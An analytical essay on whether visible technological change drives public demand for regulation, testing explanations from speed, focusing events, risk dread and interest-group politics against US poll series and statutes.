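# Does visible technological change make the public want new technology regulated?

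## The question, and four explanations to test

Atomic energy and the internet both changed quickly in full public view, but Congress strictly regulated only atomic energy early on. Most people first heard of atomic energy in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. A year later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put fissile material and the plants that produced it under government ownership. Half a century after that, the internet spread from universities into ordinary homes within a few years. Its users could watch it change from month to month, and Congress left most of it to them and the companies that built it.

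The contrast complicates the common assumption that technological change leads people to call for regulation. *Technological Innovation*, a textbook chapter on law and new technology (Yeung and Ranchordás 2024), starts from the observation that it often does. "Often" allows for exceptions such as the internet, but it does not explain why people call for regulation of some technologies and not others, or why governments only sometimes respond.

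### A chain of three links

The assumption conflates several things that researchers measure separately. *Visible technological change* is change that ordinary people notice, through use, through the news or through its effects on them. It doesn't always match the pace of the underlying science, because a firm can put an old method into a popular product and a laboratory can make rapid advances that the public doesn't see. *Perceived speed* is how fast people tell pollsters that a technology, or life in general, is changing. *Regulatory appetite* is the share of the public who say they want a technology regulated, slowed or banned. *Regulatory action* means binding laws, agency rules, court orders and treaties. It excludes bills that fail in committee, hearings and companies' voluntary codes.

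In these terms, the assumption is that visible change raises perceived speed, which raises regulatory appetite, which in turn produces regulatory action.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. People may adopt a new product and get used to it so quickly that nothing seems to be speeding up. They may feel that life is speeding up and enjoy it. Or most of them may want rules for years and get none, because hardly anyone chooses how to vote based on the issue. Political scientists use *salience* to mean how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, for example when they vote or name the country's main problem. Seven people in ten can tell a pollster that they favour regulating a technology while almost none of them would bring it up unasked. Researchers also disagree about how closely policy follows public opinion, whether or not an issue is salient.

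Vague question wording makes the links harder to tell apart. An April 2026 Irish Times column, *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, cites a poll in which 60 per cent of registered US voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30 per cent thought the pace was right and 6 per cent thought it was too slow. "Too quickly" combines an estimate of speed with a judgement about it. A respondent could give that answer and want no new law, or think the pace is about right and still want strict rules.

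Two research designs help separate cause from coincidence. In a *survey experiment*, respondents randomly receive different information, so a difference in their answers must come from what they read or saw. In a *before-and-after survey*, researchers ask comparable samples the same questions before and after an event. This measures reactions to real news, but there is no control group, so anything else that happened in between may have changed the answers.

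Causation can also run the other way, with people who want regulation making the public afraid. Adam Thierer argued this about the internet in a working paper, which Kiesling's *How Fear Affects Policy* summarises with approval. Thierer calls a moral panic over a particular new technology a "technopanic". He says advocates cause one through "threat inflation", rhetoric that exaggerates the harm a technology may do, above all to children, until people demand government action. His cases were online child safety, violent media, privacy and cybersecurity. Kiesling added digital electricity meters. Some people claimed that the meters' radio signals made them ill. No scientific evidence supported the claim, but California and Maine let customers refuse the meters.

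Thierer's evidence is campaigners' rhetoric, which shows that they tried to frighten people. Dated polls could test whether they succeeded, because concern should then rise after the campaign and not before it. Not all alarming forecasts come from people who want regulation. The Irish Times column quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on "unusually painful" disruption of the labour market, at a time when political leaders in Washington and London were pressing for faster adoption. A single poll taken at such a time cannot separate what people have noticed for themselves from what executives have told them.

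### Speed itself

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic argument from speed in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He criticized economic liberals for accepting whatever social consequences the Industrial Revolution brought. He thought it was common sense that a community should slow, if it can, "a process of undirected change, the pace of which is deemed too fast".

Polanyi's example is the enclosure of English land under the Tudors. Lords hedged in open fields and commons and turned ploughland into sheep pasture because wool paid better, and the people who had farmed the land lost their houses and their work. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown fought the resulting depopulation, but its laws did not stop enclosure. Landlords had their own servants sworn onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. Nineteenth-century historians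 concluded that the laws had been useless. Polanyi answered that they had slowed enclosure down, which was their purpose. Whether displaced farm workers find another living depends on how fast the old one disappears and how fast they can adjust. The wool trade did England a great deal of good and later gave rise to the cotton industry, but he thought the same change might have ruined the country if it had happened faster.

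He offers little evidence for this. He concedes in the same chapter that the legislation never seemed to obstruct enclosure seriously, and most of his evidence that it worked as a brake is that England survived.

The word "undirected" also matters to the argument. The Irish Times column, which applies the passage to AI, interprets it to mean that a pace feels too fast when people lack the means to cope with it, so better safety nets and training would make the same pace tolerable. It cites the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati for the economic version of this point. If two countries reach the same technology, one at a rate its labour market can absorb and the other faster than displaced workers can find new jobs, only the second suffers lasting damage. On this reading, the public's appetite for regulation should depend on how far change outpaces people's ability to adjust, and people in two countries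 who see the same technology moving at the same speed may reasonably want different regulation.

Polanyi was also writing about statesmen, not public opinion. The Tudor Crown slowed change on the people's behalf, often against the landowners. When the people acted for themselves, in Kett's Rebellion of 1549, the landowners' side killed several thousand peasants and repealed the laws restricting enclosure. Lord Protector Somerset, who had denounced enclosure, was later executed. The public clearly wanted change slowed, but the immediate political result was less regulation.

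The American sociologist William F. Ogburn had developed a related idea in the 1920s, which he called *cultural lag*. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things). Material culture usually changes first. Adaptive culture can take many years to catch up, and in the meantime the old rules fit the new conditions badly.

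Ogburn's fullest test concerned industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer could argue in defense that a fellow worker was to blame or that the injured person had accepted the risk. This did little harm among farmers and craftsmen with simple tools, but by 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade. Ogburn had no accident statistics for that year, so he applied a rate from 1913, about one death a year for every thousand men, and estimated some 3,500 deaths. Even if the true rate had been half as high, he argued, the country already needed laws providing automatic compensation for injured workers. He estimated that this need began between 1850 and 1870 and that the law met it satisfactorily by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

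Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the delay did not come from a shortage of ideas. One cause Ogburn listed was that most American state legislatures met only every two years. A more important one was that one class of people needed the law but society as a whole had to pass it, and the classes that would bear the cost saw little benefit for themselves.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea fared, records that it revived briefly when atomic power arrived and that critics called it subjective. The criticism is fair, because anyone measuring a lag must first decide when the law should have changed, and a supporter of workers' compensation will choose an earlier date than an opponent. Ogburn conceded that in many cases the existence of a lag was a matter of argument and opinion.

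The two versions of the argument from speed lead to different predictions. If Polanyi is right about what communities want, people should want more regulation as they perceive technology changing faster, even before it has hurt anyone, and they should ask above all for a slower pace. If Ogburn is right, law should arrive late whatever people want. A statute on atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima is hard to reconcile with a lag of decades, although Ogburn allowed that a society with enough foresight might adapt at once.

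### Harm that people can see

Perhaps people ask for rules when something goes wrong, and the pace of change matters little. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. He described policy-making as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes the balance of the parties and the national mood. A law becomes possible when the three come together, and a disaster can bring them together.

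Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out the elements of the tighter definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policy-makers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

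Some disasters lead to new policy, but many change nothing. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 transformed aviation security around the world. School shootings in the United States also capture enormous attention but seldom lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues say this is because the subject is bitterly divided, and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. They also cite research in which single events rarely created an opportunity for legislation, while repeated experience of the same failure did.

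The definition of a focusing event fits slow damage poorly. DeLeo and colleagues asked whether COVID-19 counted as one, and tracked mentions of disease outbreaks in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic strongly affected what both covered, but it didn't meet the definition because experts had expected something like it, it struck everywhere, and it unfolded over months. Still, bad statistics that accumulate quickly can affect government much as a sudden disaster does. A technology that harms people gradually, for instance through lost jobs, might therefore provoke a strong reaction without a dramatic accident, provided that the figures worsen fast enough.

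Anthony Downs described in 1972 what happens to public attention once people have taken alarm. Downs called it the *issue-attention cycle* and illustrated it with the environment. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, lists its five stages, and Cahn explains what moves an issue from one to the next:

1. In the pre-problem stage experts and advocates recognise a problem that the wider public has not noticed.
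2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow when some crisis brings the problem to everyone's attention.
3. People then realise what significant progress would cost, and their support softens.
4. Intense public interest gradually declines.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue passes into what Downs called a "twilight realm", where attention is low and interest revives only now and then.

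The cycle seems to be bad news for anyone who hopes that public alarm will produce law, since the alarm fades as soon as people see what solving the problem would require. Birkland's work gives more reason for hope, because an event can leave behind institutions that outlast the attention. Hogwood's test of the cycle on American policy offers some support for this, as organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Governments apparently do act while public concern is high, and an agency founded then does not disappear when news coverage fades.

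If harm drives public demand for regulation, demand should jump after an accident or scandal, however fast the technology is changing, and binding law should follow quickly or not at all. The Oil Pollution Act came about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill. A technology that changes very fast without a widely seen disaster should escape regulation, as the early internet broadly did. With atomic energy, Hiroshima was both the public's first sight of the technology and a demonstration of the worst it could do, so the rapid law that followed could be explained equally well by harm or by speed.

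### The character of the risk

Hiroshima also made atomic energy frightening in a way that few technologies are. From the late 1970s onward, psychologists who study risk perception, most prominently Paul Slovic, found that lay people give great weight to two qualities when they judge hazards, rather than ranking them by expected deaths. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other is unfamiliarity, the sense that a hazard is new, that its effects may take years to appear and that even scientists do not fully understand it.

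Public dread of a technology can be far out of proportion to the deaths it causes, as with nuclear power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes about 35 deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths, to the disaster. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010. The article calculates that the country could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators, suffered as many as three Chernobyls a year, and still saved thousands of lives. It lists dread of a nuclear accident among the conditions that made strict control of the industry possible.

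The good safety record of Western reactors is partly due to the redundant safety systems and intensive training that came with strict control. Nobody knows what the record would have been without them, so it doesn't show that the dread was misplaced. Still, the gap between fear and harm is informative about the politics of regulation, because people would have feared coal more than nuclear power if they had responded only to visible harm.

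If dread drives the appetite for regulation, that appetite should be high from the start, before any accident, and a clean safety record should do little to reduce it. Accidents should matter more for dreaded technologies than for others, so that even one that kills nobody, such as Three Mile Island in 1979, can have large political effects. The appetite should decline as people become familiar with the technology. A technology that people choose to bring into their own homes should meet little resistance however fast it changes, which makes the character of the risk a plausible reason why the internet met little resistance in the 1990s. This reasoning could be circular, because years of publicity and strict regulation may themselves cause people to dread a technology, so the most useful ratings of dread are those from before the laws were passed.

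### Organised interests and institutions

Even when a frightened public wants a law, the people who would bear its costs can oppose it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a proposal depends on who bears its costs and who receives its benefits. In the late 1970s, he sent students into government agencies to test "capture" theory, the claim that industries come to control their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' guide to *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book Wilson edited. He thought the theory was misguided and developed an alternative in the book's concluding chapter.

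Costs may fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many, and so may benefits, which makes four combinations. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a reminiscence of Wilson as a teacher and scholar, names the kind of politics that results from each combination, and Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a teaching slide, gives an example of each.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
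|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics (harbour and river works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Safety rules for a new technology usually fall into the same category as the tax loophole. A handful of firms would bear most of the cost, so they have strong reason to organise against the rules. The benefit is a slightly lower risk for everyone, which gives no one much reason to fight for the rules. Such a law needs an entrepreneur in Wilson's sense, meaning a legislator, official or campaigner who acts for a scattered public, often with the help of a scandal.

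This partly resolves the puzzle of atomic energy and the internet. By 1946 the American government had paid for and directed the whole atomic project, and hardly any private business stood to lose from public ownership. By the time anyone proposed general rules for the internet, they would have burdened a fast-growing industry and millions of enthusiastic users.

Timing therefore matters to the balance of interests. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody yet knows enough about the harms to choose a new one. Once the harms are plain, firms and users have come to depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* (2016) explains this problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma* after the British scholar David Collingridge.

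History has been less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does damage in familiar ways. Exhaust from a new engine obeys the same chemistry as exhaust from an old one, so regulators already know something about the harm. Advocates of controls tend to fail once or twice and succeed later, as the damage grows and cleaner methods become cheaper. Americans, for example, had millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

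Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why the losing rounds can last so long. In 1993 they published a theory of *punctuated equilibrium*, in which bursts of change interrupt long stretches of stability. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the theory's central idea, the *policy monopoly*, in which a small circle of officials, legislators and industry experts controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. As long as the issue is seen as technical, it stays with that circle and little changes. The monopoly breaks down, and change follows, when critics redefine the issue, perhaps from "energy supply" to "public safety", and take it to a court, a state legislature or a different committee of Congress, where the old circle has no special standing.

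Predicting law from polls can go wrong because laws may not change in proportion to public opinion. Support for regulation might rise by a few points a year for a decade without producing any laws, and then a modest further increase might produce several at once. A long period without new laws is therefore weak evidence that public opinion has no effect, and it is similarly hard to conclude from a sudden burst of laws that opinion has suddenly changed.

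### How regulation can hide its own causes

Even the appetite side of the chain is hard to read from polling trends, because people respond to what government has already done. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, set out the standard account. A thermostat calls for heat while a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm. In the same way, people ask for more of a policy when government does less than they would like, and stop asking once it has done enough. In symbols,

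R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level actually in force, and R is the public's relative preference, its wish for more or less than it has. R can rise because people come to want more or because government does less. It can fall because people come to want less or because government has given them what they asked for.

Suppose that one could score the strictness of regulation of some technology from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented.

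| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Actual level (P) | Wish for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change becomes visible | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| People notice rapid change; no new law | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Government passes a substantial law | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Government goes further than people want | 60 | 65 | −5 |

Between the first situation and the third, the level of regulation that people want rises by half, and the government responds. A pollster who asks "Do you want more regulation, less, or about the same as now?" in both situations will still find no difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that visible change had no effect on opinion. In the fourth situation, the poll would appear to show a backlash against regulation, although people want far more of it than they used to. Pollsters can partly avoid this problem by asking about a specific rule, such as whether a company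 should need a licence before it sells a product, because the answers depend less on current law.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending. Since 1973, a national survey had asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on various things. He subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little", then compared yearly changes in that figure with changes in the sums Congress had appropriated for defence and five social programmes. When appropriations rose, support for more spending fell, as the model predicts.

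Researchers disagree about how people know what government has done. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka credit television and newspaper coverage, which they find gives a good indication of where policy is heading. They add that the public as a whole responds, not only its best-informed members. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, doubt that most people follow policy even that closely. They propose that people infer the direction of policy from the president's party, since nearly everyone knows which party holds the White House and most know that Democrats favour more government and Republicans less.

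If the thermostat works through this shortcut, it should fail on issues where the parties do not take opposite sides. Atkinson and colleagues give NASA funding as an example. Wlezien had also left space exploration out of his main analysis, partly because opinion on it did not move much with opinion on the other programmes. New technologies often arrive before the parties have settled on opposing positions, so the thermostat may be weak at first, and a flat trend may mean that little has changed. Once the parties divide over a technology, the same trend could conceal a large change.

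Regulation also differs from spending in that it can shrink without anyone cutting it. A law can cover less and less of an industry while its text stays the same, because new products fall outside definitions written for old ones. In the model, P then falls and people want more regulation, even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. This is Ogburn's lag as it affects public opinion, and it gives visible change a second way to increase demand for regulation, one that doesn't depend on anyone feeling hurried.

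The four explanations differ most clearly over timing, which one can check against dated polls and statutes.

| Explanation | When appetite for regulation rises | When binding law arrives | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | As people notice faster change, before any accident | Years or decades after the change | Perceived speed climbs and appetite stays put |
| Visible harm | Suddenly, after an accident or scandal, then fades | Within a year or two of the event, or not at all | Strict law with no prior harm |
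| Character of the risk | From the start for dreaded and unfamiliar technologies; falls with familiarity | Early, without waiting for an accident | Lax rules for a dreaded technology, or strict ones for a familiar and voluntary one |
| Interests and institutions | At no set time; appetite alone changes little | In bursts, either before an industry has formed or when a policy monopoly breaks | Law that tightens steadily in step with opinion, over the industry's opposition |

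## Polls over time and across technologies

*Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020* (Miller, Laspra and colleagues, 2024) analyses US survey data that begin in 1957. Since then, interviewers have asked Americans in some form whether science "makes our way of life change too fast". This long record of perceived speed should help to show whether people want more regulation when they notice technology speeding up, but the statement does not mention regulation. Polls that compare technologies fill part of the gap, because in some of them people also say how strictly government should control each one.

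### The "too fast" series

The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) reports comparable poll results from 1979 onwards. *Science and Technology*, from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science, extends these results to 2022, and NORC's *Americans’ Evolving Views on Science* (2025) adds one from September 2025. NORC is a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the General Social Survey, a national survey that began in 1972.

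| Survey | Per cent who agreed that science makes life change too fast |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation's own surveys | 53 (1979), 49 (1983), 44 (1985), 40 (1988), 37 (1990), 38 (1992), 37 (1995), 36 (1997), 41 (1999), 39 (2001) |
| University of Michigan, Survey of Consumer Attitudes | 33 (2004) |
| General Social Survey | 44 (2006), 46 (2008), 51 (2010), 42 (2012), 52 (2014), 51 (2016), 49 (2018), 47 (2022) |
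| NORC, AmeriSpeak panel | 29 (2025) |

Agreement fell by 17 points between 1979 and 1997. It stayed close to its low, never rising above 41 per cent, from 1995 to 2001, when the internet spread fastest and going online changed from a hobby into something most American adults did. If the speed explanation were right, agreement should have risen in those years. Some respondents may not have thought of the internet as "science", but it was the most visible technological change in a generation, and it had little apparent effect on the only long-running measure of whether people thought life was changing too fast.

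The later rise is harder to interpret because the surveys changed. NCSES puts average agreement at 41 per cent from 1995 to 2012 and 50 per cent from 2014 to 2022, which looks like growing unease, but the first period spans three survey organisations. Between the last National Science Foundation survey in 2001 and the first General Social Survey reading in 2006, agreement that life was changing too fast rose by five points. Agreement that science would bring more opportunities for the next generation and agreement that the federal government should fund basic research each rose by six. The new survey probably drew more agreement with any statement. It is less likely that Americans became both more worried and more enthusiastic about science by almost the same amount.

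In the General Social Survey alone, average agreement rose from 46 per cent in 2006–2012 to 50 per cent in 2014–2022, less than half the official rise. Much of this smaller rise depends on 2012, when agreement dropped to 42 per cent before returning to 52 per cent two years later. Chance alone rarely produces a nine-point change in samples of this size, and no obvious event explains the dip. Shifts of a few points in this series are therefore not worth interpreting.

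The 2004 reading has a different problem because it is the only one the University of Michigan supplied. The share who strongly disagreed rose that year from 5 to 11 per cent. Responses to the two favourable statements about science barely changed, so a general reluctance to agree cannot explain the drop in agreement. The drop may have been real, but there is no other Michigan reading to compare it with.

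The 29 per cent for 2025 stands out in the table, but it is not comparable with the other figures. NORC interprets it as growing comfort with the pace of science, and contrasts it with 41 per cent in 1998. That date seems to be a mistake. According to the General Social Survey's record of the question (*scichng*), interviewers asked it in that form only in 1988, when 595 people agreed and 854 disagreed, which is 41 per cent agreement. They offered two answers, "agree" and "disagree", whereas the National Science Foundation offered four, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The Foundation's survey found 40 per cent agreement that year, so the number of options apparently made little difference.

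How people answered probably mattered more. The General Social Survey relied on face-to-face interviews until 2004, then added the telephone and later the web. In 2025, 94 per cent of the 1,122 panel members answered online. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, and a web form exerts less of that pressure. Agreement with all three statements in the 2025 survey was lower than in earlier readings, whether the statement was favourable to science or critical of it. Agreement that scientists pry into things they should leave alone fell from 33 to 27 per cent, and support for funding research without immediate benefits fell from 88 per cent in 2022 to 77 per cent. If the public had simply grown more comfortable with science, support for funding it should not have fallen. Some of the fall in "too fast" may still be genuine, but the figure cannot support a claim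 that perceived speed rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The results change again when people are offered a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline* (2023) asked 8,842 adults about the pace at which science was changing life. A third said "too quickly", 15 per cent said "too slowly" and 51 per cent said the pace was about right. An agree-or-disagree question has no middle answer for people who are broadly content, and they may agree out of politeness. We also can't infer much from either question about views of a single technology such as AI, which most voters in the Irish Times column's poll thought was moving too quickly.

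### What people mean by "too fast"

People who think science makes life change too fast do not necessarily want science slowed down. In the 2022 General Social Survey, 47 per cent of respondents said science made life change too fast, and 88 per cent wanted the federal government to fund basic research. At least 35 per cent must have said both, or about three-quarters of those who thought life was changing too fast. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that two dimensions were needed to describe American attitudes to science and technology. A single scale from friendly to hostile would have missed people who held both views.

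Agreement also depends on what people know. In 2018, 61 per cent of those who did worst on a short test of scientific facts thought life was changing too fast, against 36 per cent of those who did best (National Science Board, 2020). People who follow science closely are presumably the first to notice when it speeds up, yet they are the least likely to complain about its pace. For many respondents, agreement may reflect a sense of being left behind more than an observation about technology.

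Party politics complicates the link between thinking change is too fast and wanting regulation. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican thought science was changing life too quickly, compared with 24 per cent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Republicans also generally want less government, so any effect of perceived speed on support for regulation has to overcome that preference.

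### The series beside the statute book

The table lists seven well-known federal laws on computing, communications and genetics, with the nearest poll readings before and after each. The comparison shows how little can be concluded from a trend line.

| Law | Year | Reading before | Reading after or in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act | 1986 | 44 (1985) | 40 (1988) |
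| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | 1991 | 37 (1990) | 38 (1992) |
| Telecommunications Act | 1996 | 37 (1995) | 36 (1997) |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | 1998 | 36 (1997) | 41 (1999) |
| CAN-SPAM Act (unsolicited email) | 2003 | 39 (2001) | 33 (2004) |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | 2008 | 44 (2006) | 46 (2008) |
| FOSTA (websites and sex trafficking) | 2018 | 51 (2016) | 49 (2018) |

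Four of the seven laws passed when about 40 per cent of Americans or fewer thought life was changing too fast. This suggests that Congress does not need widespread unease about the pace of science before it legislates on a technology. Congress did not pass a burst of similar laws between 2010 and 2016, when polls put the share near 50 per cent, so unease is not enough by itself.

The table can't support further conclusions, such as that unease discourages legislation, because the result depends on which laws are included. In 2016 Congress overhauled chemical safety law and required labels on genetically engineered food, and adding those two laws would fill the apparent gap. Much of the Telecommunications Act removed restrictions on companies, so it would be wrong to count it as a response to demand for regulation.

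Low concern about science in general can also coexist with strong demand for a particular rule. Parents in 1998 could have been content with the pace of science but alarmed about websites collecting their children's details. With two or more years between them, the surveys were also too infrequent to catch a reaction that faded within months of a scandal.

Allowing for Ogburn's cultural lag makes it even easier to match polls to laws. With a lag of 17 years, the 1979 opinion peak of 53 per cent lines up with the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and appears to have produced it. Unless a theory fixes the lag in advance, almost any pattern of laws will fit almost any series of polls.

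### Rating many hazards at once

Comparing technologies at a single time avoids the problem of changing survey methods. The best-known way to do this, which psychologists call the *psychometric paradigm*, grew out of an argument about how much danger a society should accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer this from accident statistics, assuming that society had already found roughly the right balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted his assumption and asked people directly. Their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, founded this approach.

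Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the method in detail because they repeated it:

1. Participants consider 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Half of them rank the list by risk of death and half by benefit to society. They give the lowest item a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion.
2. Everyone then says whether the present risk of each item is acceptable, too high or lower than it need be. Those who think it too high say how many times safer the item should become. The instructions explain that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, "such as legislation to restrict its practice".
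3. Everyone rates each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, whether science understands it, whether it can kill many people at once and whether it arouses gut-level dread.
4. The researchers average the ratings and look for characteristics that rise and fall together across the 30 items. This is factor analysis.
5. They use the resulting factors to predict how risky people think each item is and how much they want done about it.

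The fourth step replaces nine ratings with two scores. In symbols,

z(h, k) ≈ a(k) × D(h) + b(k) × U(h),

where z(h, k) is the average rating of hazard h on characteristic k, after standardising, D(h) is the hazard's score for dread and U(h) its score for being unknown. The weights a(k) and b(k) show how closely each characteristic goes with each factor. Nuclear power scores high on D because people rate it as catastrophic, uncontrollable and dreadful. Food colouring scores high on U and low on D, since its effects are delayed and poorly understood but frighten hardly anyone. In the 1978 data the two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the averages.

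The fifth step provides the link to regulation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that how strictly lay people wanted a hazard regulated was related to its position on these two factors, and that dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts seemed to judge risk mainly by expected deaths per year. Slovic repeated the finding in a 1987 article in *Science* that became the standard reference.

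Across the 30 items in the original data, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread but only 0.05 with newness. If people fear technologies because they are changing fast, one would expect the newest to look riskiest, and in 1978 they did not.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found a more confusing pattern in August 2013. They recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's online labour market and kept 75 after dropping those who had not read the instructions.

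| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their spouses | 75 online workers from across the United States |
| Share of judgements that an item should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Correlation between perceived risk and how much safer people wanted an item to be (two groups) | 0.75 and 0.66 | 0.25 and 0.19 |
| Dread and perceived risk | Correlation of 0.64 | No clear effect once the other eight characteristics are held constant |
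| Newness and perceived risk | Correlation of 0.05 | 14 points riskier for each step towards "new", on the same condition |

People still ranked the hazards in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. But newness now appeared to predict perceived risk, and dread did not. That reversal deserves little weight, because the analysis estimated nine effects from 30 items and the characteristics overlap too much for it to separate them reliably. When the researchers used the two factors instead, dread was associated with higher perceived risk, and the unknown factor, which includes newness, with lower perceived risk.

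The third row of the table shows the more important change. In 1978 people wanted the most done about the hazards they considered most dangerous, but by 2013 that connection had nearly disappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average thought the current risk acceptable. They also wanted skiing to become roughly seven to twelve times safer, which suggests that a few extreme answers can distort the averages in such a small sample. Even so, people can clearly consider something very risky without wanting it regulated.

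Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people demanded less extra safety in 2013 partly because regulation had already made many of the items safer. Wlezien's thermostat would produce the same result. The Oregon participants were a liberal, environmentally minded group, which may account for some of the difference. In 1978 people wanted greater safety in half of all cases, on a list that included bicycles and lawnmowers, so a poll majority for tighter regulation of a new technology may not reflect any special concern about it.

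Familiarity seems to reduce some fears more than others. Between the two studies, nuclear power went from the extreme end of the unknown factor to tenth place among the 30 items, yet remained the most dreaded. A generation of living with reactors had made the risk seem better understood but not tolerable. This counts against the idea that people always want less regulation as they get used to a technology.

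The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks the psychometric paradigm's reputation rests on a misleading method that researchers have repeated many times. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the paradigm leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and in attitudes to policy unexplained. He gives little weight to novelty or to dread, which he says researchers have measured badly. He considers trust in science more important than trust in the people who manage a risk.

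Part of this dispute arises because some researchers average people's answers and others don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average risk ratings vary between hazards with a variance of 1, that individuals' ratings vary around each average with a variance of 4, and that dread explains 80 per cent of the variance between hazards. Averaging 75 people's answers removes nearly all the individual variation, and dread then explains 0.8 / (1 + 4/75), or about 76 per cent, of what is left. If a researcher instead analyses every answer separately, dread explains 0.8 / (1 + 4), or 16 per cent, of the variance. Both calculations are correct, but only the first would lead a researcher to conclude that dread explains public opinion.

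Slovic and colleagues had answered earlier critics who said that the approach ignored social and political conflict. They replied that knowing how people think about hazards is useful even if it cannot settle every question, and conceded that there was "no universal cognitive map". That defence is reasonable for questions about averages, such as why people want stricter rules for reactors than for food colouring. Sjöberg's objection has more force when the aim is to explain differences between individuals, such as why one voter wants AI regulated and a neighbour does not. His criticism does not support the speed explanation, however, since he and the 1978 study agree that novelty matters little.

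### Californians and twelve future technologies

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay came closer to asking about technological change itself. In the summer of 1972, their interviewers spent about an hour with each of 980 adults in California. The first question on the subject asked what had changed most in the average citizen's life since 1945, without mentioning any particular invention. *They watch and wonder* (La Porte and Metlay 1973) reports that almost half the sample named at least one technological change.

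Noticing technological change did not produce a clear demand for control. In *Technology observed*, La Porte and Metlay (1974) asked the same people about three arguments against regulating inventions. About 52 per cent rejected the claim that any attempt to control inventions would make life worse, and 37 per cent accepted it. Respondents rejected the argument that regulation wrongly interferes with people's right to buy what they like by 47 to 45 per cent, but accepted the argument that regulators don't know enough to do the job by 47 to 43 per cent. La Porte and Metlay described a plurality for regulation, which is generous given how close these figures are.

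Respondents viewed science much more favourably than technology, and some 86 per cent agreed that scientists must be free to study things with no obvious use. This distinction makes the "too fast" series harder to interpret, because its wording presents science as the cause of changes that people may blame on the companies and governments applying it.

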